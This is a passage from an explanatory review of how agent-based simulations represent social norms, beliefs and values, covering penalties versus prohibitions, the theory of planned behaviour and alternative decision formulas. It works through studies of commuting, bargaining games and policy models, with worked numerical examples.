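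Whether others can detect a violation can also matter. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Bicchieri and Chavez let proposers choose between $5 each, $8 for themselves and $2 for the partner, or a coin toss between the two. Most players believed others considered the coin toss as fair as the even split. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when partners could see that they had. When partners could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose the $8 split. A fixed penalty for unfair offers would have been too large in one condition or too small in the other.

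The switch requires everyone else to comply, which is stricter than most real norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people differ in how many others they think must follow a norm before they will, and in how many they believe follow it. A modeller can give each agent its own threshold and let it estimate compliance from the behaviour it observes, much as agents in Mercuur and colleagues' bargaining simulations learn norms from one another's behaviour.

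The spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. Suppose ten colleagues all leave the parking spaces free, and their thresholds are 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A newcomer who ignores the rule replaces the colleague with the lowest threshold. Compliance falls to 90%, so the colleague who needs 100% stops complying. That lowers compliance to 80%, so the colleague who needs 90% stops too, and this continues until nobody follows the rule. If all ten had shared the average threshold of 55%, the newcomer would have changed nobody else's behaviour. A survey that reported only the average would give the same result for both offices.

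Observed behaviour can also enter an agent's utility directly, without a threshold. Greener, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating social norms into a configurable agent-based model*, do this for 111,166 simulated commuters in the London borough of Waltham Forest. Each day, every agent calculates a norm term for walking, cycling, driving and public transport:

norm term = share of friends who used it the day before × weight on friends + share of neighbours who did × weight on neighbours + its desirability in the agent's subculture × weight on subculture

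The first two parts are descriptive norms. The third is closer to an injunctive norm, since it represents what the agent's subculture admires. The agent adds its own habits, adjusts for congestion, and compares the result with the disutility of each way of travelling, which depends on distance, weather and the neighbourhood.

Greener and colleagues then banned cars every Wednesday. The odds of walking or cycling rose by 77.7% over the whole week, raising the share of such journeys from about 8% to about 14%. The odds rose by 70.3% even on days when agents could drive. The ban changed agents' habits and what they saw their friends and neighbours do, and both effects carried over to the rest of the week.

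The agents' personal characteristics come from census and household survey data, but the three subcultures are hypothetical and the environmental data are uncalibrated. Greener and colleagues say the model needs further calibration and validation, and that they did not intend it to make accurate predictions. The 70.3% is therefore an illustration of how far such a feedback could go under one set of assumptions, not an estimate for Waltham Forest.

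### Penalties and prohibitions

The Wednesday ban is a hard limit, but the norm term only makes some choices more attractive, so an agent that uses it will break a norm whenever the gain is large enough. The rating scale makes this worse because N(a) cannot fall below −1. With Krupka and Weber's estimates, avoiding even the most inappropriate action is worth at most $5.66. They explained the rating task with the example of someone who finds a wallet in a coffee shop. An agent with their weights would almost certainly keep the wallet if it held $50. Keeping all the money in a laboratory game already scores −0.80, so robbery could score at most 0.20 lower.

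A larger penalty makes a violation less attractive but doesn't forbid it, though in some models a large enough penalty has the same effect as a prohibition. The commuter's weights add up to 1 and her scores lie between 0 and 1, so the car's utility can never exceed the bus's by more than 1, and a penalty above 1 works as a prohibition. This no longer holds when utilities add up over many steps. Suppose the neighbour could get a permanent parking space by lying once about having children. The car gives her 0.12 more utility than the bus each day, so after nine days the gain would exceed a single penalty of 1.

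A hard limit removes the forbidden option from the list, so the agent cannot violate the norm, however much it would gain. The option stays unavailable even when the commuter has a broken ankle and cannot walk to the bus stop, so the modeller has to foresee such cases and write an exception for each. Two hard limits can also conflict. If the office forbids late arrival and the buses are on strike, she may have no permitted option, while an agent with penalties could still choose the least bad one.

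Hard limits also fit real behaviour poorly. In the standard dictator game, 16 of the 52 dictators kept everything, even though that choice was rated −0.80. A model that forbade it would assign zero probability to what nearly a third of them did. For a simulation of real people, a penalty is usually better, provided the modeller checks how large the gains in the simulation can get. For an AI system that acts on people's behalf, a hard limit makes more sense for the few actions that no gain should justify, if the designer can define those actions precisely.

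### Norms as probabilities

A modeller can also set the probability of an action directly, without a utility function. One agent-based model of a Western city with a majority and a minority group does this for social contacts. Norms determine how likely two agents are to interact when they meet in the neighbourhood or at a social event, depending on their group, age and gender. The agents also work, marry, have children and die, and their attitudes change through the people they meet.

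One humanities scholar estimated the probabilities from experience, the literature on norms and discussions with colleagues. The probability is 1 for two men from the majority, who are free to interact whenever they meet, and 0 for a man from the majority and a girl from the minority.

The modellers ran the city simulation 30 times over 30 simulated years in each of three conditions. The baseline had no norms, so every probability was 1. The second condition used the scholar's estimates, and the third halved every probability below 1 to represent a more conservative society. The number of contacts differed significantly between the baseline and the scholar's norms (p < 0.01), but not between the scholar's norms and the stricter version (p = 0.9).

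In a second experiment, the modellers tested a policy of encouraging all children to mix, by setting every probability between children to 1 and leaving the other norms in place. They measured suspicion between the groups on a scale where lower is better:

| | Baseline without norms | Norms and the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, whole population | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Suspicion, minority | 0.61 | 0.35 |
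| Shared norms, whole population | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The norms produced the whole improvement. Suspicion was more than a third lower than in the baseline in the city with both norms and the policy, while shared norms, a measure of cultural integration, were almost unchanged. The city with norms and no policy had virtually the same results. Anyone who compared the city with both only with the baseline would have credited the improvement to the policy.

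The modellers wanted to show that including norms changes a simulation's results, and their experiments show this for their model. They say they were not trying to validate the outcomes. They also suggest that the exact numbers matter little as long as the relative sizes are right, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They tried only one alternative set of numbers, and although they found no significant difference in the total number of contacts, the two simulated societies may have differed in other ways.

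The baseline also makes a strong assumption about norms, because setting every probability to 1 treats all contacts as equally acceptable. Surprisingly, a city with more barriers to contact had less suspicion. That result depends on how the model turns meetings into attitudes, and a different rule might reverse it.

Surveys could replace the scholar's estimates. Researchers could ask residents how acceptable others would find each kind of contact, or how often such contacts take place. The first question measures an injunctive norm and the second a descriptive one. Only the second gives a probability without further assumptions. Fixed probabilities don't respond to incentives. If the city paid for mixed sports clubs, agents with a probability of 0 would still never speak to each other, whereas agents with a penalty for contact might.

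### Choosing norms by the values they serve

All these encodings take the norms as given. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, ask which norms an authority should adopt, and use values to choose between them. They define a norm as an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to certain people and a certain action, and they keep values separate from norms.

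The authority starts with a list of candidate norms and the relations between them. In an example about airport border control, one norm lets all passengers cross freely, another requires everyone to register a passport, and a third requires everyone to fill in a form. The first conflicts with the other two, which can replace each other. A fourth norm requires the form only from locals, and a fifth only from visitors. A program searches for a set of norms that has no conflicts or redundancy, fits the budget, represents as many of the candidates as possible and supports the values that society prefers.

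The program checks only for conflicts that someone has listed. Serramia and colleagues present free crossing for everyone and a required form for locals as an acceptable set of norms. But they describe free crossing as requiring no further action from any passenger, which contradicts the form requirement. The program accepts the set because the two norms aren't listed as conflicting.

A later version of the method calculates how far each norm serves each value. For each value, it scores doing an action and not doing it from −1 to 1. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores, and a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign. A permission counts for a fraction of an obligation, and the authority chooses that fraction. The program multiplies each result by the value's weight and adds up the products.

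Suppose people find rubbish in their path. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. An obligation to clean up changes each value by half the difference between its two scores, so it promotes civility by 0.4 and reduces timeliness by 0.5. If civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1, the obligation scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all the rubbish one can see scores 0, because it takes so much more time, and permission to kick the rubbish aside scores −1. The program therefore chooses the first obligation. An agent can then treat it as a penalty or a hard limit, so the reasons for having a norm stay separate from how agents follow it.

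The researchers applied this version to Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic with data from the European Values Study. The candidate norms were to permit or prohibit each of two actions, divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The values were religiosity and permissiveness, with weights and scores from the same questions that Lera-Leri and colleagues used for their 34 countries. The program selected norms permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Religious Czechs judged adoption negatively, but their judgment had less effect on the result because permissiveness had a much larger weight than religiosity.

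For Sweden, the published calculation for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The weights, 0.44 and 0.61, add up to 1.05 instead of 1, so one of them is probably a misprint. Correcting either one would leave the total above 0.5, so the choice would not change.

The values contribute very little to these results. If the scores are average answers, the weighted total is essentially the country's average opinion of the action, as with Lera-Leri and colleagues' numbers, so the program permits whatever the average respondent approves of and prohibits the rest. For the values to make a difference, the survey would have to measure how far respondents think permitting divorce serves each value, separately from whether they approve of divorce.

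## Encoding beliefs

A commuter who avoids the bus may care a great deal about safety, or she may overestimate how often buses crash. Accident statistics would change her mind only in the second case. To predict how agents respond to new information, a modeller therefore has to encode beliefs in the promotion scores or the outcome probabilities, not in the value weights.

### Equal weights, different beliefs

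When the result of an action is uncertain, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A person's expected utility for action a is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability she gives it, and added up:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, p(o | a) is how likely she thinks o is if she chooses a, and U(o) is the weighted sum for o.

Suppose Anna and Ben both give safety a weight of 0.6 and low cost a weight of 0.4. The car has a utility of 0.60 for both of them. The bus scores 0.9 on low cost. On safety it scores 0.8 if the company looks after its brakes and 0 if it doesn't, so its utility is 0.84 with good brakes and 0.36 with bad ones. They disagree only about the brakes:

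| | Probability of good brakes | Expected utility of the bus | Utility of the car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 | Bus |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Car |

A modeller could get the same totals without probabilities by averaging the safety scores, which gives the bus 0.6 for Anna and 0.32 for Ben. This works because utility here is proportional to the score. If someone dreads a small chance of disaster more than the average score reflects, the modeller needs the probabilities.

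Now suppose the modeller assumes that Ben, like Anna, scores the bus at 0.6 on safety. To explain why Ben drives, the modeller must then raise his weight on safety above 0.75. Later, the company publishes inspection records that convince Ben there is a 75% chance the brakes are good. The real Ben switches to the bus, but the simulated Ben keeps driving because his safety score for the bus already reflected that belief.

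### Why choices are not enough

Researchers who see only what people choose often can't tell beliefs from preferences. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject an offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski works out the best offer for proposers with different aims and beliefs. With $10 to divide, the offers are:

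| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants only her own money | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for nothing to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six kinds of proposer offer an even split, and two of those four are entirely selfish, so an even split does not show whether a proposer is selfish. The dictator game avoids this problem because the partner cannot refuse.

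Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also make people seem indifferent to things they care about. Economists who study why people go to college have to make assumptions about what students expect to earn. Manski shows that if economists wrongly assume that students take their own ability into account when predicting their earnings, they may conclude that students don't care about earnings.

Collecting more choices may not do much to separate beliefs from utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision-makers with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both from their choices. Neither could be estimated precisely, because a change in the estimated beliefs could offset a change in the estimated utilities. Helzner then added choices between gambles with stated probabilities, which don't depend on beliefs. With unlimited data,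 these choices would reveal the utilities. At realistic sample sizes, adding them made the range of plausible utilities less than 1% narrower than adding the same number of ordinary choices did.

Researchers who know either a person's beliefs or her utility function can infer the other from her choices. The 2026 review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* reports that choices can largely reveal what a person believes about causes and effects if her utility function is known and some further conditions hold. A modeller who is trying to estimate the utility function can't use this method.

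Since the early 1990s, economists have measured beliefs by asking survey respondents for the percent chance that they will lose their job, become a victim of crime or earn more than a certain amount. A number is more useful than "fairly likely", which different people use for different probabilities. Some respondents say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, so Manski suggests letting people give a range. Modellers should also check that each respondent's answers are consistent. A respondent might say that parking fees reduce traffic and that less traffic makes buses faster, but deny that parking fees would make buses faster.

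### The theory of planned behaviour

Many modellers base their account of beliefs on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on her attitude to doing it, the perceived norm (whether she thinks people who matter to her would approve) and perceived control (how easy she thinks it would be). Intention and perceived control then predict what she does.

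Beliefs lie behind all three. The formula for attitude is:

attitude = sum over outcomes of (strength of the belief that the action leads to the outcome × how good or bad the outcome is)

This has the same form as the weighted sum, except that the strength of a belief replaces the promotion score and the evaluation of an outcome replaces the value weight. Similarly, the perceived norm combines beliefs about who would approve with the wish to comply with those people, and perceived control combines beliefs about obstacles with how much each obstacle matters.

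*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) combined 185 studies of the theory. Attitude, perceived norm and perceived control together explained 39% of the variance in intentions. Intention and perceived control explained 27% of the variance in behaviour. They explained 31% when people reported their own behaviour, but only about 20% when researchers observed it or took it from records.

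In the meta-analysis, intention correlated at 0.49 with attitude, 0.43 with perceived control and 0.34 with the perceived norm. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the perceived norm alone explains about 12% of the variance in intention. Modellers sometimes overstate the meta-analysis's results. *Changing minds about electric cars* (Wolf, Schröder and colleagues, 2014) cites it for the claim that intentions explain roughly a third of the variance in behaviour, but its figure for intentions alone is 22%.

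The perceived norm looks like a weak predictor of intention partly because many studies measure it badly. Its correlation with intention was 0.28 in studies that used a single question and 0.38 in those that used several. A modeller whose survey has only one question about social pressure will probably build agents that respond too weakly to it.

### Regression coefficients as weights

To turn the theory into an agent, modellers usually run a regression on survey data, which finds the coefficients that best predict respondents' intentions from their attitudes, perceived norms and perceived control. The coefficients then become the agent's weights:

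intention = w(attitude) × attitude + w(norm) × perceived norm + w(control) × perceived control

*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) describes several such models, including one in which Kaufmann and colleagues applied this formula to farmers in two new EU member states deciding whether to farm organically. All three inputs run from −1 to 1. A farmer converts if her intention exceeds a threshold, set at the average intention of surveyed farmers who had not converted but wanted to. When two farmers talk, the listener's perceived norm moves towards the speaker's intention.

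Suppose the coefficients on attitude, perceived norm and perceived control are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.3. A farmer with an attitude of 0.6, a perceived norm of −0.5 and perceived control of 0.2 has an intention of 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.26, so she doesn't convert. If talking to her neighbours raises the perceived norm to 0, her intention rises to 0.36 and she converts.

Other modellers estimate separate coefficients for different groups. Schwarz and Ernst did this for lifestyle groups in a German model of water-saving devices, and Sopha and colleagues for clusters of Norwegian households choosing a heating system. Some modellers use a threshold to get from intention to action and others use a regression, according to *Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024).

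Regression coefficients are doubtful weights for an individual because they describe how intentions differ between people, not how one person's intention would change if her beliefs did. Farmers who already plan to convert may think better of organic farming because of that plan, in which case improving other farmers' attitudes would raise their intentions by less than the coefficient suggests. The formula also leaves most of the variance in intentions unexplained, so agents that follow it without randomness will be more predictable than people.

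Another difficulty is that an attitude mixes beliefs with values. A farmer may dislike organic farming because she expects low yields or because she doesn't care about the soil. To simulate an information campaign, the modeller needs to know the beliefs and evaluations behind the attitude separately.

The same theory can also produce very different models. Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen who were deciding whether to install solar panels. They ran three versions of the theory on the same data. One was their own, one followed Schwarz and Ernst, and one followed a solar-panel model by Rai and Robinson. They then let 55% of households misjudge how quickly the panels would pay for themselves:

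| Version | How perceived control enters | Adoption, correct beliefs | Adoption, some mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muelder and Filatova | Income barrier with a random element | 91% | 91% |
| After Schwarz and Ernst | Part of the utility | 75% | 77% |
| After Rai and Robinson | Barrier that compares income with payback | 58% | 98% |

A council using the last version would conclude that telling residents the truth about solar panels sharply reduces the number who buy them. This result probably depends heavily on how the model represents mistakes. Each household draws a new error every half year, so over 15 years it has many chances to be far too optimistic, and one may be enough to get it past the barrier. A household firmly convinced that solar panels never pay off would behave quite differently.

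Developers of agents that run on language models use the theory without coefficients. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes agents that foraged among predators. Each agent's instructions included a short text about its attitude to risk and what it intended to do when a choice was risky. The researchers tested eight texts and kept three, which produced risk-taking scores of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40, compared with 0.74 for humans. The texts did not mention predators or the chance of an attack, so the agents had to learn about these from experience. This kept their attitude to risk separate from their beliefs about how large the risk was.

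### Electric cars in Berlin

Wolf and colleagues modelled individual beliefs in much more detail to find out which policies might persuade people in Berlin to switch to electric cars. Focus groups helped them identify eight needs that affect how people travel, including independence, security, comfort and low cost. They then surveyed 675 residents online and represented each respondent as one agent.

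Respondents rated how important each need was to them and how they felt about it. They also rated how well each of five options (a conventional car, an electric car, public transport, a bicycle and car sharing) met each need, which gave 40 beliefs per person. For example, they rated whether an electric car offered the flexibility they needed. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

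Each agent's preferences come from a network that links needs to options, rather than from a weighted sum. A program repeatedly updates the activation of every need and option until the values settle, and the agent prefers the option with the highest activation. A need's influence on an option is the strength of the link × the activation of the need × (1 + the feeling attached to the need). A feeling of +1 therefore doubles a need's influence compared with a neutral feeling, and a feeling of −1 removes it.

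Options can also influence how important needs seem. An environmentalist who decides to take the bus may conclude that independence is less important than they thought, whereas in a weighted sum a choice never changes the weights.

Agents talk to others who live nearby and resemble them in characteristics such as age and income. They exchange facts, which change beliefs about how well an option meets a need, and enthusiasm, which changes feelings about the option. Wolf and colleagues based the size of these changes on an experiment. People with a very favourable belief reported that it grew 8.3% stronger after a favourable statement, but only 0.3% weaker after an unfavourable one.

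The simulated policies changed beliefs about electric cars and left the importance of people's needs alone:

| Policy | Belief about electric cars that it strengthens | Share preferring electric cars at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15% |
| City zone reserved for zero-emission vehicles | They offer independence and less stress | 30% |
| Exemption from motor tax | They are cheap | 29% |
| €5,000 subsidy for buyers | They are cheap | 31% |

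The zone worked fastest, briefly raising the electric car share above 50% in two of the four types of traveller before some agents switched back. In the most environmentally minded group, electric cars mainly replaced public transport and bicycles, which would partly undermine the policy's purpose. The shares published for the four groups imply a baseline of about 19%, not 15%, so the policies may have raised the overall share by about 70% instead of doubling it.

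The ranking of the policies depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They chose which beliefs each policy would strengthen and scaled the change by respondents' guesses about how much the policy would influence them. The €5,000 subsidy enters the model only through those guesses, so the model can't predict the effect of a €10,000 subsidy. A real zone would also make conventional cars less useful, but the simulated zone only improved beliefs about electric cars. The results describe preferences, and many people who would prefer an electric car may never buy one.

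### Cyclists who think cycling is safe

*An agent-based model of modal choice with perception biases and habits* (Adam and Gaudou, 2024) keeps the weighted sum and puts the beliefs in the promotion scores. Its agents choose between car, bicycle, bus and walking on six criteria: ecology, comfort, price, time, practicality and safety. The weights are the agent's priorities, and each score is a value shared by all agents, multiplied by a factor for the agent's own bias. Each agent has 24 of these factors, one for each combination of mode and criterion.

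The shared values, which Adam and Gaudou call "objective", come from a survey of 650 people, mostly reached through French university mailing lists, rather than from measurements of prices, journey times or accidents. Adam and Gaudou took the median rating from the users of each mode and averaged these medians, weighting each by how many French commuters use that mode. They then built 200 agents from the average answers of each group of users, with some random variation in priorities.

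People generally rated the mode of transport they used more highly than others did. The average rating for the safety of cycling was 4.6 out of 10 overall and 4.3 among people who didn't cycle to work, which implies about 5.4 among cyclists. Cyclists gave safety a lower priority than average (5.4 against 6.2). They seem to cycle both because they care less about safety and because they think cycling is safer, and their choices alone would not have shown this.

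In Adam and Gaudou's transport simulation, agents often repeat their usual choice without thinking, and the stronger the habit, the more it biases their perceptions. When the researchers made cycling safer, few agents took it up until the researchers erased everyone's habits. When they removed the biases instead, fewer agents took the bus, because bus users had been overrating it.

Some of these biases may be accurate beliefs about different circumstances. A cyclist with a quiet route may be right that her journey is safe, and someone who lives next to a bus stop may be right that the bus is practical. The model also assumes that habits shape perceptions, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out the reverse. If people take up cycling because they think it is safe, erasing their habits would not make their ratings more neutral.

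### Convictions that are both belief and value

Religious and moral convictions are harder to classify as beliefs or values. The conviction that God forbids divorce is a claim about what is true, but it guides a person much as a value does, and statistics about divorced families won't change it. Factual claims can also express a moral view. A respondent who says that homosexual couples make worse parents may simply disapprove of them.

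Expected utility handles religious convictions badly. The modeller would need a probability that divorce offends God and a number for how bad that would be. If the other utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the loss from offending God is 1,000, even a respondent who thinks the chance is 1% will never divorce.

Lera-Leri and colleagues treat religiosity as a value with its own weight, and Schwartz's questionnaire counts religious customs under tradition. This is simple, but it gives the same weight to a person who fears God and one who just enjoys the festivals. Some psychologists instead add a moral norm to the theory of planned behaviour by asking whether a person thinks an action is wrong regardless of what others think. Armitage and Conner report that such measures predict intentions for several kinds of behaviour better than the theory's other factors alone.

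Researchers have also applied networks like the Berlin agents' to religion. Because feelings affect the whole network, such a network can represent people who believe what they want to be true. But the modeller can no longer change one belief and assume everything else stays the same.

A survey can sort some convictions by asking respondents what would change their minds. For example, it could ask someone who opposes adoption by homosexual couples whether she would still oppose it if she learned that the children did just as well. If so, the modeller should put her conviction in the weights, or make it a hard limit if nothing could outweigh it. If not, the conviction belongs in the promotion scores. Some respondents will refuse to accept the premise, and their answers won't show where the conviction belongs.

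## From weights to decisions

An agent with value weights, promotion scores and beliefs still needs a rule for choosing. So far, the commuter's agent has added up the weighted scores and picked the option with the highest total. Other rules can lead to a different choice from the same numbers.

### One commuter, three choices

Suppose a neighbour offers the commuter a place in a shared car. Riding with him is cheaper than taking her own car but less safe, because she doesn't know how well he drives. Her weights are still 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on low cost.

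| | Safety | Low cost | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Shared car | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Under the weighted sum, she takes the bus. A threshold rule accepts only options that meet a minimum score on every value. If she requires at least 0.65 for safety and 0.4 for low cost, only the shared car qualifies. Strict priority compares the options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. If safety comes first, she takes her own car.

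The threshold rule does not use the weights, and strict priority uses only their order. If her weights changed to 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum would select her own car instead, but the other two rules would give the same result as before.

A weighted sum lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this in AI systems, where a gain in user satisfaction could offset a violation of privacy or safety. It suggests constraints or strict priority instead. But under strict priority with safety first, the commuter would drive even if her car were only 0.001 safer than the bus and cost ten times as much. Cost would matter only when the safety scores tied exactly, which is rare when scores have several decimals. The villagers in Heidari and colleagues' simulation avoid this problem because they attend to whichever value is furthest below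 its target, and that value changes over time.

A threshold rule may leave several options or none. Mercuur and colleagues decided against it for their bargaining agents because an agent in a simulation always has to do something. A modeller can also combine the rules by setting a minimum for safety, like the hard limits that represent prohibitions, and applying the weighted sum to the remaining options. A safety minimum of 0.65 rules out the bus, and the shared car then scores 0.62, compared with 0.60 for her own car.

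Under probabilistic choice, the agent is more likely to choose a better option but doesn't always choose the best one. Larger weights make her choices more predictable. With weights of 6 and 4, the logit model gives the bus a probability of 60%, the shared car 22% and her own car 18%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities are 36%, 32% and 32%.

Some randomness makes sense in a simulation because real commuters vary, but it would be odd for an assistant to recommend the worst option 18% of the time. The logit model also handles near-duplicate options badly. If a second company starts running an identical bus, the commuter's total probability of taking a bus rises from 60% to 75%, even though she has no meaningfully new option.

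### Three formulas for dividing money

Mercuur and colleagues compared several formulas in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the proposer's split and leave both with nothing. In their version, the proposer demands part of 1,000 units of money.

Each agent has a weight w on wealth and a weight f on fairness, which add up to 2. The wealth score is the agent's share of the money. The fairness score is 1 for an even split and falls steadily to 0 when one player gets everything. A demand for 700 therefore scores 0.7 on wealth and 0.6 on fairness.

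One of the formulas is the weighted sum:

utility = w × wealth + f × fairness

Above 500, each 100 units the proposer demands adds 0.1 to the wealth score and takes 0.2 from the fairness score, so utility changes by 0.1w − 0.2f. The proposer therefore demands exactly half if w is less than twice f, and everything if w is more than twice f. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on the split: raising w from 1.9 to 2.1 times f moves the demand from half the money to all of it.

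The second formula divides by the scores:

utility = −w / (wealth + c) − f / (fairness + c)

The original study does not give a number for the constant c. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, set it at 0.5. Under this formula, a loss of fairness hurts more when little fairness is left, so the proposer can stop partway. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best demand between 500 and 1,000:

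demand = 1,000 × (2.5 − 0.5k) / (2 + k), where k = √(2f / w)

| Weight on wealth ÷ weight on fairness | Demand, weighted sum | Demand, divide formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 525 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 609 |
| 2 | Anything from 500 to 1,000 | 667 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 743 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 900 |

The choice of formula also affects which offers responders accept. Responders compare the utility of an offer with that of a rejection, which Mercuur and colleagues score as 0 on wealth and 1 on fairness. With equal weights, responders reject offers below 333 under the weighted sum but accept anything above about 173 under the divide formula.

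The third formula is w − wealth + f − fairness. In this printed form, the weights add the same amount to the utility of every demand, so they cannot affect the choice. The formula may be a misprint. Mercuur and colleagues chose the divide formula because they judged that only that formula would produce demands that follow a bell curve, as human demands do.

### How the agents compared with people

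Mercuur and colleagues compared their value agents and two other kinds of agent with human data from five earlier studies. The data included 5,950 demands and replies, 310 of them from first rounds.

Self-interested agents learned from experience. A proposer started with equal scores for eleven possible demands, from nothing to everything. It chose each demand with probability proportional to its score, then added the money it earned to that demand's score. Responders used the same method to learn the highest demand to accept.

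Norm-following agents inferred what others expected of them. A responder accepted demands up to the average it had seen. A proposer demanded the midpoint between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted.

Mercuur and colleagues let the agents play until their behaviour settled, which took about 500 rounds for the self-interested agents and 15 for the norm followers. They compared that settled behaviour with people's first-round behaviour, assuming that people bring habits from everyday bargaining to the laboratory.

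| | Mean demand | Standard deviation of demands | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, first round | 562 | 129 | 0.81 |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 0.82 |
| Learning self-interested agents | 551 | 259 | 0.60 |
| Norm-following agents | 494 | 178 | 0.50 |

The self-interested agents' average demand was close to the human one, but only because responders rejected so many of their demands. People make moderate demands even though responders accept most of them. The norm followers' results mostly reflect their starting behavior, since agents that had not yet seen a norm acted at random, with an average demand of about 500 and an acceptance rate of about 0.5. Other starting points could make their demands match human ones, but their acceptance rate always settled near 0.5 or 1.

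The value agents' near-perfect match shows that the divide formula can produce human averages, but not that people's values produce them. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of the mean and spread of the difference between the two weights, and kept the one that came closest to the human mean demand and acceptance rate. They calibrated two numbers to reproduce two averages without validating the result, and the weights did not come from a value survey.

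The fitted weights also look odd as a description of people. The average agent weights fairness about 1.8 times as heavily as wealth, and about one agent in ten has a negative weight on wealth, unless the program excluded such cases. If c is 0.5, about 65% of the agents demand exactly half, so the demands don't form the bell curve that Mercuur and colleagues chose the formula to produce. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the distribution of weights against separate data on people's values, which would be a much harder test.

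Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, took their weights from outside the game. They used their own judgement to convert Geert Hofstede's country scores on cultural dimensions such as individualism into weights of 1, 2 or 4 for a weighted sum. With $100 to divide, simulated Germans offered $36.88 on average and real Germans offered $36.70. Simulated Israelis offered an average of $21.66, while real Israelis offered $41.71.

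Across the nine countries, the simulated offers were wrong by about $5 on average. Guessing $37 for every country would have been wrong by about $4, so the country scores did not make the predictions more accurate. Nouri and colleagues then learned weights from play in four countries. These weights reproduced behaviour better than a model that maximised only the player's own money, although the weights learned from American proposers fitted Yugoslav proposers better than American ones.

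### Ten rounds

Mercuur and colleagues also tested whether the agents change over repeated rounds as people do. The agents started from human first-round behaviour. Human demands rose slightly, from 562 in the first round to 584 in the tenth, while the acceptance rate dipped and then rose to 0.87.

Value agents cannot reproduce any such change, because their weights are fixed and they don't learn. The self-interested agents fell outside the 95% confidence interval for human averages on both measures. The norm followers' demands stayed within that interval in almost every round, but their acceptance rate dropped to about 0.5 after the first round, because each responder had taken the first demand it saw as its limit and about half of the next demands were higher.

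Mixing the two kinds of agent worked better. With about 10 norm followers among the 32 players, most of the averages fell within the human range, but no mix produced the late rise in acceptance. Demands matched best when most agents followed norms, and acceptance when most followed values. This doesn't show that real proposers think about norms and real responders about values, because each group's behaviour in the simulation depended on the other's.

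Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues put values and norms into the same agent:

demand = v × demand based on values + (1 − v) × demand based on norms

Averaging two demands makes sense when they are amounts of money, but an agent cannot average a car and a bus. Even after fitting, these agents came to demand too much, asking for 647 in the tenth round compared with 584 for people.

Different weights can also produce the same demand. Suppose an agent would demand 700 based on its values alone and 600 based on its norm alone. If v is 0.5, it will demand 650, and so will an agent with v at 1 that would demand 650 based on its values. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had a program play further rounds with an agent to tell such cases apart. This method can't recover the exact weights of agents that care strongly about fairness, because all such agents would demand exactly half based on their values.

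### When values can be added

The divide formula still adds up one term for each value, so a modeller could get the same choices from an ordinary weighted sum by replacing each score s with −1 / (s + 0.5). The bargaining results therefore count against making each term linear in its score, but not against adding the terms together.

Adding a term for each value is justified under preferential independence, which requires that the way a person trades some values against each other does not depend on the levels of the remaining values, as long as those levels are the same for every option. Suppose a patient would pay €20,000 for another year of life without pain but nothing for another year in agony. Her trade-off between money and time depends on pain, so no formula that adds separate terms for money, years of life and pain can represent her preferences. The modeller could combine years of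 life and pain into a single measure, such as pain-free years.

With three or more values, preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that a sum with one term per value can represent a person's preferences, though the terms may be curved. With only two values, independence requires little more than that a better score on either value is always an improvement, so a sum also requires the person's trade-offs at different score levels to be consistent with one another.

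Independence is a condition on preferences, so it can hold even when outcomes are correlated. On Shanghai's roads, fast routes also save fuel, but a driver can still trade time for fuel at a fixed rate. A survey can test for independence by asking the same trade-off question twice, once with a third value at a high level and once with it at a low level. If the answers differ by more than people's answers usually vary when a question is repeated, the plain sum is wrong.

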